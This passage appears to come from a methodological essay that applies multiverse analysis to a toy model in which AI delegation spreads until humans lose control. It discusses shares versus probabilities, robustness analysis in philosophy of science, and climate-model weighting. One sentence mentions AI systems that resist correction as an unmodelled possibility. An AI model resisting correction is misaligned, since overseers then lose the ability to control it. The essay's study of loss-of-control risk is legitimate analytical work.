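| Option | Ends at 0 | Ends at 1/3 | Ends at 1 | Disempowerment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 0 | 2 | 10 | 83% of 12 |
| Fixed sanction | 11 | 0 | 1 | 8% of 12 |
| Weakening sanction | 9 | 0 | 3 | 25% of 12 |
| Constant saving | 7 | 0 | 5 | 42% of 12 |
| Falling saving | 8 | 2 | 2 | 17% of 12 |
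| Rising saving | 5 | 0 | 7 | 58% of 12 |
| No competitive gain | 11 | 2 | 5 | 28% of 18 |
| Competitive gain of 0.25 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% of 18 |
| Start at 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 28% of 18 |
| Start at 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 50% of 18 |

For sets with many choices, *IPMAN* proposes a decision tree. The program divides the specifications into two groups by whichever options best separate the results, divides each group again, and then prunes the divisions that explain little. For this model, the tree would first separate "no sanction" from the two kinds of sanction. It would then divide the specifications without a sanction by the saving, and those with one by the starting point. A pruned tree can leave out some choices entirely, so *IPMAN* advises authors to print the complete list of options beside it. It also advises them to fix the amount of pruning in advance or say that they chose it after seeing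 the results.

### Which choices matter most

The third item is a variance breakdown, which shows how much of the disagreement among specifications comes from each choice. Code disempowerment as 1 and any other result as 0. The variance of a yes-or-no result is the share of ones times the share of zeros:

- total variance = 0.389 × 0.611 = 0.238

The disempowerment shares for the three sanction options are 0.833, 0.083 and 0.250. They differ from the overall share of 0.389 by 0.444, −0.306 and −0.139. The mean of the squared differences is 0.103. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.238 shows that the choice of sanction accounts for 43.5 percent of the variance. The same calculation gives 12.3 percent for the saving and 5.2 percent each for competition and the starting point. The remaining 33.8 percent comes from interactions between choices.

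Software can produce such a breakdown automatically, but it often does so by fitting a second statistical model to the results. *Package {specr}*, a manual for an R tool, includes an example that fits a multilevel model with a term for each choice but none for combinations of choices. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, argue that the second model is unnecessary when the analyst has run every specification, and that it can mislead. When they fitted a linear regression to the hurricane multiverse, it explained only about half of the variation.

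They instead compare the specifications directly. To measure the full influence of the sanction, hold the saving, the competitive gain and the starting point fixed, switch among the three sanction options, and calculate the variance of the results. Then repeat this for all 12 combinations of the other choices and take the average. Unlike the first calculation, this one includes every interaction that involves the sanction:

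| Choice | Share of variance on its own | Share including interactions | Combinations of the other choices in which it can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 43.5% | 70.1% | 9 of 12 |
| Saving | 12.3% | 39.0% | 5 of 12 |
| Competition | 5.2% | 23.4% | 4 of 18 |
| Starting point | 5.2% | 23.4% | 4 of 18 |

The percentages in the third column add up to more than 100 because an interaction between two choices counts towards both. The last column is probably the most useful for readers who don't think in variances.

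The starting point shows why interactions belong in the report. It makes no difference without a sanction, but with a weakening sanction, three of the six specifications that start at 0.6 end in disempowerment and none that start at 0.1 do. In this model, acting early therefore decides the outcome in half of the cases where enforcement weakens, which a policy adviser who saw only the 5.2 percent might miss. Rewolinski and colleagues found a more extreme case among the hurricane regressions. Whether damage was measured in dollars or log dollars had almost no effect on its own, but this choice ranked third of seven once they counted interactions.

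Averages can also hide a large effect that occurs in only a few specifications. Rewolinski and colleagues invented an example with 12 two-option choices and 4,096 specifications, in which one choice cuts a system's accuracy by 30 percentage points, but only when six others are each set to a particular option. That choice ranks last by average influence but first by the largest change it can cause. Ranking by largest change doesn't separate the four choices in the delegation model, because each can move the final *x* from 0 to 1 in at least one combination.

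Because the verdict is yes or no, the report can also show where it changes. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) proposes dividing the possible choices into regions that give the same discrete outcome and finding the boundaries between them. With a competitive gain of 0.25 and a constant saving, the advantage without a sanction is 0.35, so this is the boundary above which a fixed sanction stops delegation from spreading. The option on the list, 0.5, is well above it. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3, which is below the boundary, raises the number of specifications with a fixed sanction that end in disempowerment from one to four of 12, and the overall share rises to 47.2 percent.

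### What 38.9 percent means

The 38.9 percent is a share of the 36 listed specifications, not the probability of disempowerment in the real world. The results show that people can lose control under this equation but don't have to, and that the listed assumptions about competition and cost don't determine which happens without an assumption about sanctions. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* treats the specifications as a fixed set that the analyst chose, without assuming that they are a random sample of possible analyses or that their frequencies are probabilities. *IPMAN* recommends a "possibilistic" reading, in which every result that occurs counts as possible, however often it occurs. Whether anyone could justify giving the 36 specifications equal weight is a separate question.

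The share also doesn't refute a modeller who published only one of the 36 specifications. Suppose that specification had a competitive gain, a constant saving and no sanction, and the modeller concluded that delegation takes over. That conclusion follows from those assumptions at either starting point. *Making Uncertainty Visible* argues that a multiverse analysis should identify the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or reverses, and not simply declare it wrong. Here the condition is that any fixed sanction stays below 0.35.

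The percentage itself is easy to move. Each row below makes one change to the original analysis:

| Change | Specifications ending in disempowerment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 36 | 38.9% |
| Add a near-copy of "no sanction" | 24 of 48 | 50.0% |
| Add a near-copy of "fixed sanction" | 15 of 48 | 31.3% |
| Leave out "no sanction" | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Lower the outcome threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 | 16 of 36 | 44.4% |
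| Require *x* to pass 0.9 within 20 units of time | 11 of 36 | 30.6% |

The near-copy of "no sanction" could be a token fine of 0.001. It gives the same result as no fine in all 12 combinations, so including it adds ten cases of disempowerment without testing a meaningfully different assumption. An analyst who wanted a lower share of disempowerment cases could instead list fixed sanctions of 0.5 and 0.51.

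Climate scientists have the same problem when they average the results of many models. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, point out that an exact duplicate of a model adds no value and shifts the combined result towards that model's result. More than a quarter of the models they examined used some variant of the same atmosphere component. They proposed weights that account for both how similar the models are and how closely they match observations. In the delegation model, giving half weight to both "no sanction" and the token fine brings the share back to 38.9 percent.

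Finding the duplicates takes more care. Sanderson and colleagues compared the climates that the models produced, because tracing shared code through every model would have been a huge task. Here, the analyst should compare *A*(*x*) over its whole range, because 20 specifications end at 0 for different reasons and comparing only final results would wrongly match them. A fine of 0.001 shifts *A*(*x*) by only 0.001 everywhere, so the specifications with and without that fine are near-duplicates.

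Leaving out "no sanction" has the largest effect in the table, and teams could reasonably disagree about whether to do it. One might argue that every country has liability law, so an organisation that delegates everything always risks some penalty. Another might reply that an unenforced penalty is equivalent to no sanction. The exclusion also changes which choice looks most important. Among the remaining 24 specifications, the starting point explains 20 percent of the variance on its own, the saving 17.5 percent, and sanctions and competition 5 percent each. Sanctions came first in the original ranking mainly because the list included the option of having none. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their method, that omitting choices or options directly alters the rankings.

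Any outcome threshold from 1/3 up to just below 1 gives the same 14 specifications, so choosing 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.5 makes no difference. A threshold of 0.3 adds the two specifications that settle at 1/3. The modeller can report this range in one sentence, so that readers don't wonder whether 0.9 was chosen to make the result more striking.

The time limit removes three specifications, including the first one solved above, which takes 44 units of time. The length of a unit depends on how quickly organisations copy one another, so setting the limit in years would require evidence about that speed.

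The two starting values are also arbitrary, but the analyst can replace them with the full range. If *x* is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, a version with a tipping value of 0.3 ends in disempowerment for 70 percent of starts. Averaging this percentage over the 18 combinations of competition, saving and sanction gives 44.2 percent. This removes one arbitrary choice, although it assumes that a world where hardly anyone delegates is as plausible a starting point as one where nearly everyone does.

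## What the share of specifications measures

In the worked example, 14 of 36 specifications (38.9 percent) ended in disempowerment. This share would be the probability of disempowerment if exactly one of the 36 described the world correctly and each was equally likely to be that one. Neither condition holds for the example or is likely to hold for a larger set.

### When a share equals a probability

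Let *w* be the probability that a given specification is the correct one, *u* the probability that none of them is, and *q* the probability of disempowerment if none is. Then:

- probability of disempowerment = (sum of *w* over the specifications that end in disempowerment) + *u* × *q*

If *u* = 0 and every *w* is 1/36, this equals 14/36. Other weights could give the same figure, but only by coincidence.

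The value of *u* is probably not close to zero, because all 36 specifications share some assumptions that could be wrong. In every one, organisations copy whichever practice has the higher payoff, and none includes voters who ban full delegation or AI systems that resist correction. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the set contains the correct model and still treats the 36 as equally likely. The listed specifications then contribute 19.4 percentage points and everything outside the list contributes between 0 and 50, so the probability could be from 19.4 to 69.4 percent.

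The weights that equal likelihood assigns depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, so the assumption isn't neutral. The example gives a third of the weight each to no sanction, a fixed sanction and a weakening sanction. Someone else might first ask whether there is a sanction, give each answer half the weight, and then split the "yes" half between the two kinds. The options are the same, but the share rises to 50 percent.

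Equal weights also imply that the choices are unrelated, but a loss of human skill might make review more expensive and weaken enforcement at the same time. Suppose a rising saving always goes with a weakening sanction, a falling saving with a fixed sanction, and a constant saving with no sanction. Each option still has a third of the weight, but the share is again 50 percent.

The specifications are also not independent draws from a larger population. A pollster who finds 38.9 percent support among 36 randomly chosen voters can calculate a standard error of √(0.389 × 0.611 / 36), or about 8 percentage points. The same calculation means nothing for 36 specifications that an analyst chose. If the analyst adds a choice between two updating schedules that never affects the verdict, the set doubles to 72 specifications, of which 28 end in disempowerment. The share stays the same and the formula's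 standard error falls to 5.7 points, even though the analyst has learned nothing new. Specifications enter a set in blocks like this, and they overlap heavily. Each of the original 36 differs from six others in only one choice.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* distinguishes the uncertainty within each specification, expressed as a probability distribution for the quantity of interest, from the differences between specifications. The paper calculates a centre for the whole set, with equal weights in its examples, and warns against confusing this centre with a posterior distribution over specifications (their probabilities given the evidence). It leaves probabilistic weights as a possible extension.

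### Why there is no joint test

When applied to data, specification-curve analysis avoids part of this problem because its joint test compares the curve from the real data with curves from shuffled data, without treating the share as a probability.

Even then, the answer depends on which specifications are included and which test is used. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* reanalyzes the hurricane data with 256 regressions that differ in how they transform the year, air pressure, wind speed and damage. Its joint test, which randomly flips the signs of the storms' contributions to the test statistic 5,000 times, gives *p* = 0.047. Simonsohn and colleagues got *p* = 0.85 when they shuffled the names and counted significant results. The two analyses cover different regressions and use different tests, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Only eight of the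 256 regressions remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and all eight used the logarithms of wind speed and damage.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman also mention doubts about whether the null hypothesis behind a *p*-value for the whole curve is sensible and matches what readers take it to mean.

A formal model has no data to shuffle. In the delegation model, an equation links the sanction to the result. An analyst could shuffle the sanction labels among the 36 results and find that the real arrangement is unusual, but this would only confirm that the equation includes the sanction.

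If the model includes chance events, its results also have ordinary statistical error. Suppose 60 of 200 runs of one specification end in disempowerment. The estimate is 30 percent, with a margin of about 6 points either way, and 20,000 runs would shrink the margin to about 0.6. If all 36 specifications had 200 runs each, the margin for their average would be at most about 1.2 points. The number of runs does not affect *u* or the weights.

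When a model includes chance events, the analyst must also decide how to count a specification whose runs end differently. Suppose 40 percent of runs end in disempowerment under every specification. The average frequency is then 40 percent, but the share of specifications in which most runs end in disempowerment is zero. The analyst should report the average or, better, the frequency for each specification.

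### Whether agreement among models is evidence

Agreement among many models may still be informative, even if the share isn't a probability. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1960s, and six of the 36 specifications can be used to test their arguments. Delegation takes over in all six, which have a competitive gain of 0.25 and no sanction but differ in the saving and the starting point. If the real world has a fixed sanction of 0.5, all six models share a false assumption. With that sanction added, delegation takes over in only one of them.

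In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) gave the classic defence of relying on agreement between models. He argued that no manageable model can be general, realistic and precise at once, so every model contains simplifications that might be driving its results. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. When such models lead to similar results, Levins calls the result a "robust theorem".

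Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments and another had a continuous range of them, and both supported the claim. But he noticed that both calculated the best possible population and ignored genetics, so he added a third model with an explicit gene. It also supported the claim, but only when the environments differed enough.

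He also gave an example of agreement that misleads. Two kinds of model implied that species with a higher growth rate, *r*, have smaller average populations. Both contained the same unintended feature, which was that a high *r* also speeds up the decline of an overcrowded population. The simpler model was the logistic equation, in which a population *x* grows towards a limit *K*. Levins pointed out that extra deaths from predators, at rate *p*, can reverse the result:

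- rate of change of *x* = *r* × *x* × (*K* − *x*)/*K* − *p* × *x*

The population now settles at *K* × (1 − *p*/*r*). With *K* = 100 and *p* = 0.1, that is 50 animals if *r* is 0.2 and 80 if *r* is 0.5, so the faster-growing species has the larger population.

The six delegation models fit the informal description of a robust theorem, but their shared conclusion is false. Their simplifications are not independent, because all six contain the same false assumption. Levins's practice is more reliable here than his slogan, because if the modeller looks for what the six models have in common and varies it, as Levins did with genetics, they no longer agree.

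Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement alone guarantees nothing. They distinguished three situations:

- We know that one of the models is true. Then a result they all share must be true.
- We know that all of them are false.
- We don't know whether any of them is true.

Modellers are almost never in the first situation, which is also the first condition for reading a share as a probability. In the other two, the agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world", and this description fits the six delegation models.

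They added that data can't test a result that all the competing models imply, because we would believe the result whichever of those models the data favored.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied by changing what a robust theorem claims. In his account it is a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a certain causal structure is present, a certain result follows. His example comes from models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, prey multiply at rate *r*, predators die at rate *m*, and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is:

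- ratio = *r* × *b* / *m*

A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. With *b* = 0.5, changing *r* from 1 to 0.8 and *m* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.57. The effect persists when the modeller adds crowding among the prey and a limit on how much a predator can eat, although these additions change much else in the model.

The lesson of the six delegation models is true if it is stated conditionally. If the competitive gain is 0.25 and there is no sanction, delegation takes over whether the saving is constant, falling or rising. The lesson doesn't apply to a world with a sanction. Weisberg accepts that someone has to show that the structure is present and that nothing else interferes. He writes that robustness analysis identifies hypotheses but doesn't confirm them, and that confirmation comes from past success in using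 the same mathematics to represent similar things.

He goes too far, though, when he suggests that instead of checking directly whether the real system has a structure, we can infer that it very likely does if a sufficiently varied set of models all share it. The six models all lack a sanction because one person wrote them that way. A set varied enough to rule out this explanation would have to include models with sanctions, and then the models would no longer all share the structure.

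In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) divide a model's assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism the modeller is interested in. Tractability assumptions are there to make the mathematics solvable, and the modeller hopes that their falsehood does no harm.

Their main case is Paul Krugman's model of why industry concentrates in one region. In the model, this happens when large-scale production is much cheaper than small-scale production, firms have strong market power and transport costs are low. Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. No one believes this assumption, but later models that made the transport cost proportional to distance gave the same result. Economists who already find the mechanism credible can be more confident in the conclusion because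 it no longer depends on that assumption.

This argument also gives the right answer for the six delegation models. Their agreement shows that the shape of the saving isn't responsible for the result, which should increase confidence that delegation will take over, but only for a reader who believes there is no sanction. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that a robust result will be misleading if the models leave out the important causes.

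In *Buyer beware*, the philosophers Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argued that some false assumptions remain in every version of a model, so agreement among versions can't establish that the model's mechanism is real. They also doubted that models made by trying a few alternatives from one's standard toolbox are independent enough to count as separate evidence. In their view, robustness analysis helps researchers discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

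One of their examples is an economics theorem that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. The theorem still holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails without the assumption that bidders value the item independently of one another, which is often false of real bidders.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answered that the auction theorem doesn't count against them, because robustness analysis reveals the theorem's dependence on a false assumption. They also objected that no model can be free of false assumptions, so a ban on them would rule out all modelling. On independence, they recommended that people other than the original modeller build the alternatives, because other people bring different skills and some will want to show that the result doesn't hold.

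Both sides are partly right about the six models. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's warning about a shared false assumption applies in full. But the modeller only has to find the falsehoods that could reverse the verdict, not remove every one. Modellers can do this for sanctions, which somebody can think of and add, but they can't do it for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

In *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, Lehtinen (2016) argues that showing that a result depends on the well-supported core of a model, and not on its discredited details, lets existing evidence for the core count towards the result. Only the evidence confirms the result. For delegation, a measured cost of review could provide some of this evidence, but the rest of the core would need support too.

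### What climate scientists learned from counting models

Climate science has faced these problems. Research groups run the same experiments on their own models, and for years the usual summary weighted each model equally. But many of the models share code or were developed from the same earlier model. Sanderson and colleagues designed their weights to correct for this.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was already cautious about treating the share of model results as a probability in its 2013 report. It called the range containing the middle 90 percent of model results for warming late this century only "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 percent. It chose the weaker term to allow for errors that the models might share.

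Weighting every model equally became harder to defend with the next generation of climate models. Their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Several of the most sensitive models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. Including these "hot" models in a plain average would have raised the forecast.

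In its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore combined the simulations with observations of past warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity. That assessment drew on the physics of clouds, the temperature record and ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The report also described many regional changes at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, instead of at a given date. A model that warms too fast can still be informative about a world 2 °C warmer.

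Modellers of disempowerment have no comparable record to check their models against, but they can adopt the other solution and report conditional results, such as "if enforcement weakens as delegation spreads, a quarter of the specifications end in disempowerment." Readers can use such a result whether or not they expect enforcement to weaken.

### Weights and ranges of weights

An analyst who wants a single number can replace equal weights with better ones. If the weight on each sanction option is *w*, and the other choices keep equal weights, the share in the worked example is:

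- share = 83.3% × *w*(none) + 8.3% × *w*(fixed) + 25% × *w*(weakening)

Weights can come from evidence about one part of the model. For example, the saving from delegation has three options, with disempowerment shares of 42 percent (constant), 17 percent (falling) and 58 percent (rising). Suppose researchers measure review costs in several industries, and their data are four times as probable under a rising saving as under either of the other options. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule gives the rising saving two thirds of the weight and the others a sixth each. The overall share rises from 38.9 to 48.6 percent. The researchers needed no evidence about disempowerment itself, but the new figure still assumes that the 36 specifications include the correct one.

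When nobody can measure part of the model, experts can supply the weights. Suppose one expert expects enforcement to weaken and gives the options weights of 10 percent (none), 30 percent (fixed) and 60 percent (weakening). The share is then 25.8 percent. If another expert expects no enforcement and gives them 60, 20 and 20 percent, the share is 56.7 percent. Averaging the two experts gives 41 percent, close to the result with equal weights, but the average doesn't show that their shares differ by more than a factor of two. Experts can also share a false assumption, just as models can. In the study of the social cost of carbon, they misjudged even the average of their own field's published estimates.

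Instead of choosing weights, the analyst can report the range over all possible weights. For the sanction options, that range runs from 8.3 percent, with all the weight on a fixed sanction, to 83.3 percent, with all the weight on no sanction. The range is wide because the example contains no information about which option is right.

If the weights on every choice can vary, the share can range from 0 to 100 percent in any set of specifications that contains both outcomes, because an analyst could put all the weight on a single specification. The range is therefore informative only if the analyst restricts the weights. For example, requiring a weight of at least 10 percent on each of the three sanction options narrows the range to 17.5 to 70 percent. Such limits are easier to defend than exact weights, since people who disagree about which option is most likely may still agree that none deserves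 less than 10 percent.

A sensible report would give the range under stated limits and the results by option first, and the equal-weight share last, because readers will remember the first number they see.

### What a share is good for

Andrew Gelman co-wrote both *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* and the 2016 paper that named multiverse analysis. Rohrer and colleagues describe the method's original purpose as reflection and critique. The analyst takes a published study and shows what its authors could plausibly have done differently. For this purpose, the set of specifications can be specific to those authors and can even mix different research questions, provided the authors might have tried them.

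Researchers later began using multiverses to persuade. Rohrer herself had used one to argue that birth order has almost no effect on various narrow personality traits, such as risk-taking. A multiverse can persuade when nearly all the results agree and readers accept the set of specifications. It failed to do so in a dispute about digital technology and teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019) concluded from a specification-curve analysis of three datasets that technology use has at most a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disputed some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

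Rohrer and colleagues are most sceptical of using a multiverse to settle a question under real uncertainty. Everyone may end up with their own set of analyses, and the number of analyses can create false certainty. A reader can criticise one analysis with some effort, but may find it impossible to criticise hundreds that each have their own flaws. They also argue that the "possibilistic" reading that *IPMAN* recommends makes sense only if every specification is justified, and that a reader who rejects one specification can ignore its result.

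They still consider the multiverse valuable, and compare it to the standard error of a proportion, the formula that gave 8 points for the pollster above. In real surveys that formula usually understates the error because it ignores people who don't respond or whose answers are misclassified, but it is a useful baseline as long as people don't take it too seriously.

Their scepticism applies more strongly to formal models, which don't even have data. But it is compatible with two uses of the disempowerment share that don't require reading it as a probability.

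The share can refute a claim that an outcome is inevitable or impossible, because one defensible counterexample is enough. In the worked example, delegation dies out from both starting points when the competitive gain is 0.25, the saving is constant and the sanction is fixed. Anyone who accepts that specification as defensible has to give up the claim that competition makes a loss of control inevitable, or find evidence against the specification. Similarly, delegation takes over under a fixed sanction when there is a competitive gain, the saving rises and 60 percent of organisations already delegate, which refutes the claim that fixed sanctions make a loss of control impossible. Each refutation depends on the quality of a single specification, not on how many others agree with it, so a critic should examine that specification as closely as a published model.

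A low share of specifications ending in disempowerment doesn't refute the claim that disempowerment is likely. With a share of only 5 percent, disempowerment could still be highly probable if those specifications are the realistic ones.

Shares by option can also guide research. The gap between the highest and lowest share is 75 percentage points for the sanction, 42 for the saving, and 22 each for competition and the starting point. Learning how enforcement works would therefore change the overall share most, if the four are about equally hard to study. The shares by option are also more robust than the overall share, because adding a near-copy of "no sanction" inflates the overall share but not the share under any of the original sanction options.

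The share under each option still depends on which options the analyst includes at the other choices. If the analyst removes the falling saving, the share under no sanction rises from 83 to 100 percent, which makes it look as if delegation always takes over without sanctions. Before spending money on a study of enforcement, the team should therefore drop each of the other options in turn and check whether the sanction still has the largest gap.
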